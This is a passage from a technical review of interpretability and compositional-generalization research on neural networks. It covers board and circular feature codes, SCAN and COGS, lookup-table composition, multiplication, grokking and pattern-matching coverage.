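Interventions confirmed that the network uses this code. In unfinished games, Nanda and colleagues flipped one disc in the network's activity by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction for that disc's square, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the intervention and 0.12 with the original study's more complicated nonlinear method. However, the board code doesn't fully explain how the network predicts moves. Late in the game, the network often predicted the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than it represented the full board correctly, perhaps because most empty squares are legal moves by then.

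Larger models also represent Othello boards. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, on the game and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy.

Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They imagine a model of the physical world with a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. This is a nonlinear code for distance but a linear code for squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law of gravity. Critics can therefore always answer a claim that some code is nonlinear by saying that the researchers picked the wrong concept.

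The reply is weaker against the onion code. Csordás and colleagues tested only two linear descriptions, single tokens and pairs, and nobody can test them all. But they also succeeded in changing chosen tokens 87% of the time by changing magnitudes, so their case does not rest only on failed searches. In the first Othello study, the successful nonlinear edits came from a flexible procedure that adjusted the activity until a nonlinear probe gave the desired reading. The onion edits instead follow a short formula, and the closing gates give an independent reason to expect that formula.

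### Adding on a clock

A third kind of result comes from small networks trained on modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock. The networks that generalise represent the numbers as points on circles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. These add up to 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, so 8 + 6 is 2.

A network has no angles to add, only coordinates. The number 8 has the coordinates (cos 240°, sin 240°) = (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 has (−1, 0). The standard formulas for the sum of two angles give the result in four multiplications:

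cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b = (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5
sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b = (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87

The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60°, which is 2 o'clock. Wrapping around needs no extra step because 420° and 60° are the same point on the circle. Researchers call this the clock algorithm.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for such circles in ordinary language models. They grouped similar directions in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders and searched for groups that represent something that can't be split into independent parts. A circle qualifies because each coordinate restricts the other (if the first is 1, the second must be 0). Latitude and longitude would not qualify, because they vary largely independently and each could have its own direction. In GPT-2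 and Mistral 7B, the researchers found circles on which the days of the week and the months of the year lay in calendar order.

A circular representation conflicts with the strong hypothesis less than an onion code does. It lies in a plane, so two linear probes can read its two coordinates, and Engels and colleagues accept that it is linear in that sense. But it contradicts an assumption that many researchers had added, that each concept takes up a single dimension.

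The researchers then gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 questions about months correctly and 29 of 49 about weekdays. GPT-2 also had the circles but answered only 10 of the month questions and 8 of the weekday questions correctly, so the circles alone don't enable a model to calculate. In Mistral and Llama, the researchers replaced one day's point on the circle with another's and set the rest of the activity at that word to its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing all the activity there, so the models evidently use the day represented on the circle in the calculation.

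*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds ordinary numbers instead of adding on the circle as the small networks do. When asked for the month six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only then converts 14 to February.

The best evidence comes from swapping activity between prompts. When Feucht and colleagues copied the part that holds the result from "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February". When they copied it from a question about months into a sum, Llama never answered with a month, and in over 60% of cases it wrote the ordinary total, such as 14 (counting some in which it wrote 114 instead). The model therefore kept 3 and 15 apart, whereas the clock algorithm would put them at the same point. Even when Llama answered a question about months wrongly, it had often reached the right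 total, such as 30 for the month 20 months after October. No circle of months was reliably readable at the layer where the model combines the two inputs, though one appeared several layers later.

When it adds, Llama represents totals on circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than on the calendar circles. A total of 14 is at the start of the first circle, four fifths of the way round the second and four tenths of the way round the third. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's feed-forward network, handle these circles for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. The toy task was therefore a good guide to the shape of the code but a poor guide to how the model uses the calendar circle. This makes sense because the small networks had learned only addition with one fixed period, while Llama already had a general method for adding.

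### Curves in large models

If a model represents the weekdays on a circle, steering in a straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the middle. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared this with steering along a curve fitted through the days in Llama 3.1 8B. Along the curve, the model's answer moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and at times unrelated words became more likely than any single day. The same difference appeared for months, letters and ages, so straight-line steering is a poor way to control the model in these cases.

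It is less clear that the points between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifts the vector for Monday slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle also represents the time of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured this shift in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are between 44° and 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. When they steered the model halfway towards the next day in prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same length in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

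Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays behave like seven separate states arranged in a circle. When they steered at an early layer, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. They attribute the smooth transitions in the earlier study to steering close to the output, where a mixture of two days' vectors turns almost directly into a mixture of two answers. But weekdays are a hard case for a continuous code, because there is nothing between Monday and Tuesday to represent. The researchers leave continuous quantities such as colour for later work.

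Line length offers a better test, because it takes many closely spaced values. In text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict where each line breaks. If the limit is 50 characters and the line already has 42, a word that needs 10 more must go on the next line. The model receives tokens without character counts, so it has to learn to count characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

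When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activity for each count of characters so far, from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), so the probe's accuracy alone did not show that the model stored the count along a line. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the averages, and removing those dimensions harmed the model's predictions mainly at line breaks. Replacing the average activity for one count with that for another changed whether the model broke the line.

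The model must compare the count with the line width, and a curve makes this easier. An attention head compares two vectors by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. If each quantity were one number on a line, this would give 42 × 50 = 2,100 in one document and 62 × 70 = 4,340 in another, although eight characters remain in both. For two points on a circle, the same operation gives the cosine of the angle between them, which depends only on how far apart they are. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate the curve of counts so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. Such a head attends strongly to the previous line break when the end of the line is near, whatever the width. Several heads with different offsets together estimate how many characters are left.

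A curve in a few dimensions also saves space at the expense of some precision. With 150 separate dimensions, the representation of each count could be similar to those of its neighbours and unrelated to all the others. In a toy calculation, the researchers arranged points on a circle with this pattern of similarity and compressed them into five dimensions. The circle became rippled, much like the curve in Claude.

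*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* applies the set-up used on Claude, a closed model, to open models. It reports that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

### Magnitudes in transformers

No one appears to have found an onion code in a transformer. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists it only for GRUs.

Magnitude carries information in transformers. When Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", uncertainty moved the activity towards the centre of the circle, by 21 to 27% when the two days were equally likely. The activity stayed in line with one of the days instead of moving round the circle towards the other. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) proposes, as a working hypothesis for transformers with one common type of normalisation,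 that direction mainly governs where attention goes. Under this hypothesis, magnitude affects how strongly later layers process the information and reflects a word's depth in the grammatical structure of its sentence. In both cases, direction identifies something and magnitude gives its degree, whereas an onion code uses magnitude to distinguish several items that share the same directions.

Gurnee and colleagues explain why a transformer would be unlikely to store a character count as the length of a vector. The longest vector would have to be far longer than the shortest to keep 150 counts distinguishable. Transformers also rescale their vectors to a standard length before each processing step, which removes most of the difference in length.

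This argument does not rule out onion codes, because rescaling multiplies the whole vector by one number. In the state (1, 0.1), the first token remains ten times as strong as the second. After the network has removed the first token, rescaling would even make the second easier to read. A more likely reason is that transformers seldom need such a code. A GRU must fit the whole list into one vector before it starts to repeat it, whereas a transformer can look back at each token through attention.

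*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong hypothesis "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. It cites onion-like codes in "recurrent networks and reduced-scale LLMs" as part of its evidence, but Csordás and colleagues, whose experiments it cites for these codes, trained only GRUs. The case against the strong hypothesis in transformers therefore rests on the circles and curves, which refute it only if a concept has to fit into a single dimension.

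## Artificial command languages and the failure to recombine known words

A network also has to handle new combinations of the words it has learned, however it stores them. People do this easily. Someone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", and someone who learns a new verb, "to dax", knows at once what "dax twice" means. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called this systematicity and argued that neural networks cannot explain it.

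Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) argue in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* that a symbolic system can swap the names in "John loves Mary" because it stores the sentence as a relation with two separate names, whereas a network need not have these parts. If a language had only four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, a network could store them as a list. Such a list doesn't explain why everyone who knows one of the sentences also knows the other three.

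Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network could behave systematically, but thought it would then merely be implementing a symbolic system. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) presents this as a dilemma in which networks either fail to reproduce systematic behaviour or reproduce it by implementing a symbolic system. An experiment can test whether networks fail to reproduce the behaviour.

### SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, ran such experiments with SCAN, a small language of commands for an imaginary agent. It has 13 words, six actions and 20,910 possible commands, each with exactly one correct sequence of actions:

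| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| turn left twice | LTURN LTURN |
| jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |
| look thrice after jump | JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK |

They trained recurrent networks of 180 designs, normally five times each, and varied which commands they withheld for the test. These are the accuracies of the design that did best overall, a two-layer LSTM, and of the best design for each test:

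| Withheld from training | Two-layer LSTM | Best design |
|---|---|---|
| A random 20% of commands | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| All commands that need 24 or more actions | 13.8% | 20.8% |
| All combinations with "turn left" | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| All combinations with "jump" | 0.08% | 1.2% |

The random split serves as the control condition. Since the same LSTM answered almost every randomly withheld command correctly, its failure on "jump" cannot mean that it was too small or that the language was too hard. It got about 93% right even after training on only 4% of the commands. However, a randomly withheld command has close relatives in the training data. For example, two long pieces of "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" each appeared in the training data 83 times. High accuracy on this split therefore doesn't show that the network had learned the rules, although someone who ran only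 this test would probably have concluded that it had.

In the "jump" and "turn left" tests, the networks trained on the bare command but on none of its combinations. LTURN also appeared in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", whereas JUMP appeared only alone. The 90% score on "turn left" does not show that the network had learned the rule, because it got "jump right and turn left twice" right but "jump right and turn left" wrong.

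A single example of "jump" on its own may be too little to show that it is the same kind of word as "walk", so Lake and Baroni added some combinations with "jump" to the training data. With eight of them, accuracy on the remaining "jump" combinations was 38.3%, and with 32 it was 88.4%. The networks could generalise from examples, but they needed many more than a learner that applied a rule to any verb would need. DataAlchemy's training examples were similarly ambiguous, because they also fitted a rule the experimenters had not intended.

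Lake and Baroni also ran a small transfer check on English-to-French translation. They added the sentence "I am daxy" to the training data 1,000 times, with an invented French equivalent. The network then correctly translated only one of eight other sentences containing "daxy", such as "you are not daxy". It got all eight right for "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions.

### COGS and a closer approach to English

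SCAN covers very little English grammar, so *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) tests networks on translating ordinary-looking English sentences into logical formulas. The test includes 21 kinds of sentence that are missing from the training data. Eighteen of them put a known word in a new role. A network might see "hedgehog" only as a subject in training, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", and then have to translate "The baby liked the hedgehog". The other three use new sentence structures. For example, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training but as subjects in the test.

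LSTMs and transformers scored 96 to 99% on sentences like those in training and 16 to 35% on sentences with combinations left out of training. The second score varied considerably with the random seed alone. Nearly all the successes on these new combinations involved known words in new roles, which *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) compares to filling in fixed templates.

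*ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) found that some of the failures had little to do with meaning. COGS names each variable in a formula after the position of a word in the sentence, so long test sentences can require names that never appeared in training. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected formula exactly. Deleting just the "x" and underscore from every variable name raised a transformer's accuracy on one kind of gap from 62% to 81%. Larger changes that preserved the meaning let even simple networks solve some sentences with new structures. The revised test remained very hard, so the format explains only part of the failure.

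### Changing the training details

*The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) kept the standard transformer design but questioned the settings, which researchers had mostly copied from machine translation. One was early stopping, which ends training when performance on familiar kinds of example stops improving. On COGS, transformers soon reach 100% on such examples but keep improving on the gaps long afterwards. Turning off early stopping in Kim and Linzen's own code raised the transformer's accuracy from 35% to 65%. Further changes, including one to how strongly the network weighs a word's position against its identity, raised it to 81%.

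The network improved only at using known words in new roles. Wu and colleagues list its score as 95% on those cases and zero on all three kinds of new structure.

For SCAN's length split, Csordás and colleagues changed how the transformer represents position. Normally each token carries its absolute position, and a network that has never written more than 22 actions learns to stop by then. They used relative positions instead, which encode how far apart two tokens are. They also moved the length limit, because the original split tests unseen word combinations as well as longer outputs. "Jump around left thrice" takes 24 actions on its own, so with a limit of 22, the training data never combines "around" and "thrice" with any verb except "turn". Such missing combinations affect 80% of the test commands.

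With the limit raised to 26 actions, a transformer that reused the same weights in every layer scored 100% with relative positions and 21% without them. At the original limit of 22, it scored only 20% with relative positions, about the share of test commands that contain no missing combination. Relative positions had therefore fixed the length problem but not the recombination problem.

### Breaking commands into parts

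Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, prompted a version of GPT-3, without further training, with eight examples of how to split a command into parts and 14 of how to translate commands into actions. For "look around right thrice and walk twice", the model first lists "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". It then translates these one after another, with its earlier answers in the prompt.

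The model solved 99.7% of the length split this way. An ordinary chain-of-thought prompt with the same 14 translation examples reached 16.2%, so the improvement came from splitting the commands. Older or differently trained versions of GPT-3 reached 61 to 76% when the commands were split.

This shows that a network can follow SCAN's rules on long commands, but not that it can discover them, which is what Lake and Baroni had tested. Zhou and colleagues chose the 14 examples to cover every rule and decided themselves how to split commands. That was feasible because, as *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) points out, SCAN's grammar has only 20 rules. The model had also learned from ordinary text, where "jump" and "twice" are common.

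### Practice on many small grammars

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) instead used meta-learning, training a transformer to learn new languages from a few examples. Each of 100,000 training episodes had its own randomly generated grammar, in which some invented words stood for coloured circles and others for operations on them. The network received up to 14 solved examples and a new instruction, and had to produce the right circles. After training, its weights stayed fixed, so it had to work out each new language from the examples in its input.

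In the language that the researchers also gave to people, "dax" could mean a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" repeats the circle before it three times, "blicket" puts one circle on both sides of another, and "kiki" swaps the order of what comes before and after it. "Wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue, green, red, green. The 25 participants, who had no special training, answered 80.7% of new instructions correctly. The network averaged 82.4% when the researchers sampled its answers, and its best run got everything right when they took its most probable answer. It also made some of the same kinds of mistake as people, but this is less impressive because the researchers had deliberately included such mistakes in its training.

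For SCAN, the meanings of words changed from one episode to the next, so the network had to look them up in the examples. The error rate on combinations with "jump" fell from 99.27% to 0.22%. On COGS, the error rate for known words in new roles fell from 6.08% to 0.87%. The network still got everything wrong on SCAN's length split and COGS's new structures.

The original failure is easy to reproduce. The 99.27% comes from a transformer trained in the standard way, and *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) reports that two-layer transformers still score zero on "jump" under every training schedule tested. But a standard transformer given different practice made almost no mistakes, so the failure was specific to particular networks trained in a particular way and did not establish a limit of neural networks in general. Lake and Baroni mostly avoided that claim in their 2018 paper,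 where they wrote of "current" models and suggested several remedies, including the learning-to-learn approach they later used.

### Whether the successes answer the original question

Lake and Baroni went further in 2023 and wrote that they had "successfully" addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas reject this claim because the challenge was to explain why systematic minds are systematic, and a network's score does not explain that. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) similarly notes that Fodor and Pylyshyn were writing about how a mind represents things as well as how it behaves.

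Goodale and Mascarenhas also argue that the network does not behave systematically. They tested a version trained without human-like mistakes on 100 random instructions in the language from the human experiment, each with every possible assignment of words to colours. It got 51 instructions right under every assignment and 25 wrong under every assignment. It was right in 46% of cases on an instruction of the form "A surround B after B thrice", where B is a colour that had only appeared alone, although it could handle "B surround B after B thrice". That contrast is weaker than it looks, because the answer to the easier instruction is the same circle six times, so a network that confused the order would still be right.

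Goodale and Mascarenhas's test of repetition is more convincing. In the training grammars, operations produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn a new word for repeating something two to eight times, though less reliably for the higher numbers. It could not learn one for repeating something once or nine times. When they trained a new network without any operations of length four, it could not reliably learn words for that length, even though its training included lengths three and five.

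In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) examined the 200 grammars that Lake and Baroni had held back for validation. If one ignores which word stands for which colour or operation, 179 of them use a set of operations that already occurred in training. The network might therefore have memorised the patterns and learned only to work out what each word stands for.

Lake and Baroni partly concede this point. They write that meta-learning works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, and that it will not by itself enable a standard network to generalise beyond them. Their method turned "jump" from an unfamiliar kind of problem into a familiar one. That is a reasonable way to build a more capable network, and Lake and Baroni suggest that children may also become systematic through practice. But it does not explain how a learner could become systematic without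 practising on problems of the same form. The comparison with people is also incomplete, since Goodale and Mascarenhas did not give their new instructions to human participants.

### Where newer models stand

Pretraining on natural text has not made these tests easy for smaller models. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on the training portions of SCAN and COGS. On SCAN's length split, the models scored 12% and 18%, about as low as the recurrent networks of 2018 did. Further training that rewarded the whole answer instead of each token raised the scores to at most 23%. Scores were 69 to 79% for combinations with "turn left" and 81 to 84% on COGS, where a model can reach 86% without solving any new structure.

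*Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) notes that other methods have achieved near-perfect scores on SCAN and COGS. But they need either extra training data or drastic design changes that nobody has shown to work on a larger scale.

Some commercial models also had trouble when the words were unfamiliar. Goodale and Mascarenhas cite a score of 58% for GPT-4 on the task with coloured circles. *DecompSR* (2025) tested GPT-4o and o4-mini on questions about the relative positions of things. Both answered 99% of one-step questions correctly in English. When nonsense words replaced the English ones, accuracy fell to 37% for GPT-4o and 51% for o4-mini, although the prompt showed the same examples in both vocabularies. The models had to work out the vocabulary as well as combine the words, so the drop does not measure recombination alone.

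None of these results covers the strongest models of late 2026, and low scores after fine-tuning are a poor guide to what such models can do. Fu and Liu trained their models on thousands of SCAN commands, and the models mostly failed on longer ones. Four years earlier, GPT-3 had solved nearly all of the longer commands with 22 examples and instructions to break each command into parts.

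## When transformers can and cannot combine functions they have learned

A SCAN command tests both whether a network has learned what the words mean and whether it can combine them. Lookup tables isolate the second ability by testing whether a transformer that has learned the functions f and g can compute g(f(x)) when it has never trained on that pair together.

Here are two functions on three letters, with both ways of combining them:

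| Letter | f | g | f, then g | g, then f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | b | a | c |
| b | c | a | c | b |
| c | a | c | b | a |

In a simple example, a function f turns the letter a into b, and a function g turns b into a. A network can compute "f, then g" by looking up a in f and then looking up the result in g, or it can memorize the outputs of "f, then g" as a separate table. Both methods fit the training data, but the memorized table doesn't help with "g, then f" if that combination is missing from training. *Memorize or generalize?* (2018) tested recurrent networks on tables like these, and several later experiments on transformers are larger versions of the same problem.

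### A hundred combinations or two thousand

*Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) used strings of six tokens from a vocabulary of ten. Each function applied one random lookup table to every token in the string. Each problem named a sequence of five functions. Each place in the sequence had its own four functions plus the option of leaving the string unchanged, which makes 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations.

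When the networks wrote out the string after each function, training on 100 combinations gave 100% accuracy across all 3,125, and training on 25 gave 75%. Training on single functions alone gave 14%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. As with "jump" in SCAN, practice with a function on its own was not enough. The order in which the networks learned short and long chains depended on the training data. After training on single functions plus ten combinations, they mastered short chains first, as expected if the success rates of the parts multiply. With 25 random combinations and no separate practice on single functions, they mastered long chains first.

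Without written steps, even training on 2,000 of the 3,125 combinations gave only 66% accuracy. A network that got the 2,000 trained combinations right and guessed on the rest would score about 68%, so this result does not show partial success at combining functions. The 38% accuracy after training on 1,000 combinations fits the same calculation.

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, also suspect that those scores mix trained and untrained combinations, so they tested only untrained ones. They used six random tables on the 26 letters and chains of two to six functions. Networks that answered directly got every untrained combination wrong, while networks that wrote out the steps got nearly all of them right.

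The direct networks did very well, however, when the chains also included a function that changes nothing. "f, g, nothing" and "f, nothing, g" are different combinations, but they give the same output for every input, so a network that has stored the outputs of one can reuse them for the other. Functions with more structure, such as sorting a string or picking out its vowels, produce many such equivalents by accident. When none of the withheld combinations had an equivalent in the training data, the direct networks' accuracy was 4%, and when all of them did, it was 70%.

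Pruthi and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3 8B after fine-tuning it to predict the output of short programs. The model improved substantially on withheld programs if the training data included other programs that did the same job, and only slightly otherwise. They acknowledge that real programs differ in many other ways, so the equivalent programs may not be the only cause of the difference.

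Their conclusion that direct models fail whenever a combination amounts to a new function is too broad. Ramesh and colleagues also combined 25 lookup tables with 25 ways of reordering the string. After training on 250 of these 625 combinations, networks that answered directly were 99% accurate over the whole set. In this task the network never has to look up the result of another lookup, and it can move a token and translate it in either order. The failures concern chains in which one lookup needs the result of another.

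Writing out steps does not always help networks handle functions in unfamiliar places. In the main experiment of Ramesh and colleagues, every function always appeared in the same place in the row. Networks trained on 100 such combinations wrote out their steps but scored only 11% when a single function moved to an unfamiliar place. Training on 100 combinations in scrambled order instead raised this score to 68%, though it was 48% when all five functions were out of place. Pruthi and colleagues found that accuracy fell steadily as the functions' usual positions in the test moved further from those in training.

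*Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) describes a related failure in networks trained by Lake and Baroni's meta-learning method. The prompt demonstrated one function that reverses the order of its inputs and another that preserves it. The networks failed to combine the two, even though the problems were within the range covered in training.

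### Multiplication and the price of a new combination

Long multiplication is a longer chain of small functions. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) draws it as a computation graph, where each node is an intermediate result connected by arrows to the numbers it depends on. For 7 × 49, the nodes include 7 × 9 = 63, the 3 to write down, the 6 to carry, 7 × 4 = 28 and 28 + 6 = 34. Writing the 34 in front of the 3 gives 343.

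In 2023, GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. OpenAI's model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof that requires a far longer chain of dependent steps than a three-digit multiplication. The paper's training experiments are less dated than its scores because they show what one kind of training failed to teach.

Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect at problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, whether or not the training examples included the working. They then kept training long after accuracy had levelled off, to see whether the model would grok the task. This cost $50,000 without the working and $40,000 with it, and did not improve its performance on larger problems.

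Dziri and colleagues' explanation is that the models match fragments of the computation graph to fragments that appeared in training. The partial calculations behind correct answers had appeared in training more often than those behind wrong answers. On four-digit by two-digit multiplication problems, a size absent from training, 82.3% of the correct answers came after intermediate steps with at least one mistake. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, because they had no access to the models' internal activity.

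They also argue mathematically that accuracy must fall exponentially as problems grow. They assume that every step has a fixed chance of error and that the model rarely recovers from an error. A model that checks its work and corrects its errors does not fit the second assumption.

A network might still learn a combination faster if it already knew the parts. *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues, 2024) measured this. In one task, the network jumps from word to word by matching the last two characters of one word to the first two of the next, and writes down the right-hand neighbour of each word it visits. Given "ab xy ab4fq wv7ql", it starts at "ab", jumps to "ab4fq" and answers "xy wv7ql". The network learned copying, copying in reverse, and jumping without writing down neighbours as separate sub-tasks.

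A transformer with 150 million weights learned all the sub-tasks but needed about a million examples to learn the full task, roughly ten times as many as for all the sub-tasks combined. Leaving out the sub-tasks made little difference, which suggests that the network did not reuse them. The same happened with multiplication, where the sub-tasks were addition and multiplying by a single digit. A simple search program given the sub-tasks as ready-made operations learned the jumping task from one example.

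Extra training signals on intermediate results, applied at two middle layers, helped a network of only 28 million weights learn the jumping task from 300,000 examples. The larger network still scored zero after that many examples. Networks that had mastered the full task also learned a sub-task somewhat faster, so their solution may contain reusable parts even though they did not build it from parts.

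### Where the facts sit

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, looked inside networks for the reason. They invented 2,000 entities linked by 200 kinds of relation and trained an eight-layer transformer on every individual fact, such as who someone's wife is or when she was born. For 95% of these facts, the training data also included some of the two-step facts that follow from them, such as the year someone's wife was born. The other 5% appeared only on their own. The networks always answered directly.

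In terms of the lookup tables, one test withheld individual entries of the "f, then g" column while training on others. The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 updates, but at that point it got at most 9.2% of the withheld entries right. After about 50 times as much training, it got almost all of them right, which is a clear case of grokking. The other test required the network to combine facts that it had only seen separately in training. Its accuracy was still zero after two million updates.

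Wang and colleagues traced this to how the network divides the two lookups between its layers. Their interventions showed that the lower layers looked up the first fact and passed on its result, and the upper layers looked up the second. The network therefore needs two copies of any fact it uses in both roles. If a fact never serves as the second step during training, training does not push the network to store it in the upper layers, so the second lookup fails.

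This also suggests why grokking happens. Storing two copies of each fact takes less space than memorising every two-step fact separately, and the saving grows with the number of two-step facts per single fact. When Wang and colleagues raised that ratio, the networks generalised sooner. Adding data at the same ratio did not have this effect. Larger networks learned in fewer updates but still failed to combine facts they had seen only individually. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) disputes part of this account. It reports that networks follow the same internal route on familiar kinds of question before and after grokking, and that a network can grok without using this route.

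Comparisons gave a different result, with the networks correctly comparing people whose ages had appeared only as single facts. To say which of two people is younger, a network can look up both ages at once in its lower layers and compare them in its higher layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact. Pengmei and colleagues' direct networks showed the same contrast.

The late generalisation is a reason for caution about the zero scores that Pruthi and colleagues report. They stopped training once their networks had fitted the training data, and at the same stage the networks of Wang and colleagues had also generalised little to new combinations.

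Writing out the intermediate step should solve the problem if a fact is stored in the wrong layers, because the network then starts its next lookup from the first layer. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (Yao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with networks that wrote the intermediate entity before the answer. These networks reached near-perfect accuracy on familiar kinds of question within about 4,000 updates. As in FTCT, they also learned to combine facts that training had presented only separately, and two layers were enough.

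Yao and colleagues also added errors to the training data. Wrong final answers did little harm when they affected fewer than a fifth of the two-step examples. Errors in both steps did much more damage, even at 5 or 10%.

Reusing the same weights in successive layers also makes every fact available for the second lookup. Wang and colleagues report that, without any written steps, this improved accuracy on facts that had appeared only on their own.

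### When two fragments count as interchangeable

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines "pattern matching" precisely enough to predict a model's failures, whereas people often use the term to judge a model after it has failed.

In the lookup tables, "f on b" and "g on c" both give c. Suppose that in the training data, applying f next gives a in both cases. A learner could conclude that the two fragments are interchangeable. If the data also includes "g on c, then g", which gives c, the learner can infer that "f on b, then g" gives c, without having seen that problem or knowing anything about the intermediate letter.

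Chang and colleagues count two fragments as interchangeable if they lead to the same output in at least k shared contexts and never lead to different outputs in a shared context. The coverage of a training set is every problem reachable from a training example by swapping interchangeable fragments. A learner that relies only on such swaps has no basis for answering problems outside the coverage.

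They tested this on random tables with 50 tokens. The network received three tokens and had to combine the first two using one table, then the result with the third using another. With 10,000 training examples, accuracy on problems outside the coverage stayed at chance, one in 50, however long the networks trained. Within the coverage, accuracy improved sooner on problems with more shared contexts. One shared context was seldom enough in practice. About 5,000 examples would have covered every test problem at k = 1, but the networks needed around 20,000 to get them all right.

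Fragments with the same intermediate result developed similar internal vectors, and the vectors were more similar when the fragments shared more contexts. Interventions confirmed that the answers depended on these vectors.

Chang and colleagues also proved how much data such a learner needs. With n tokens, and leaving aside logarithmic factors, the number of examples grows as nᶜ, where

c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

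For k = 2 this gives 2.25, and the measured exponent was 2.26. Doubling the number of tokens therefore requires almost five times as much data. The exponent hardly changed between GPT-2 models of 96 million and 1.5 billion weights, so making the network larger did not remove the need for coverage.

The learner can make fewer swaps when a variable reaches the output by more than one path. Suppose the second lookup depends on the original letter as well as the intermediate one. "f on b" and "g on c" still both give c, but the learner cannot swap them because they started from different letters and may lead to different outputs. It can still swap "f on a" and "g on a", which both start from a and give b. The learner must therefore gather evidence about each intermediate letter separately for each original letter.

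On a task of this form, networks fell short of full accuracy after training on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations. A model with 1.5 billion weights did not do noticeably better. One network reached 96% after 36,000 passes through the data, but its internal activity showed a separate code for each pairing of an intermediate result with an original token, instead of one code per intermediate result. A probe for a single code would miss what the network had stored.

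Written steps reduced the data needed. For three lookups in a row, doubling the number of tokens required about six times as much data without steps and 3.4 times as much with them. With steps, the data needed for chains of two, three and five lookups grew with the number of tokens at similar rates, because each written step turns the rest of the problem into a single lookup. Steps also helped when a variable had two paths to the output, but they did not make the model fully accurate, and the codes still depended partly on the original token. Chang and colleagues suggest that this may be why language models have had trouble with planning, though they did not test it.

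Coverage limits only a learner that can use nothing but swaps. The random tables were designed without regularities that real tasks often have, such as operations whose order does not matter, or one function used in both places. A network that learns such a regularity can answer problems outside the coverage.

### Size, variety and starting weights

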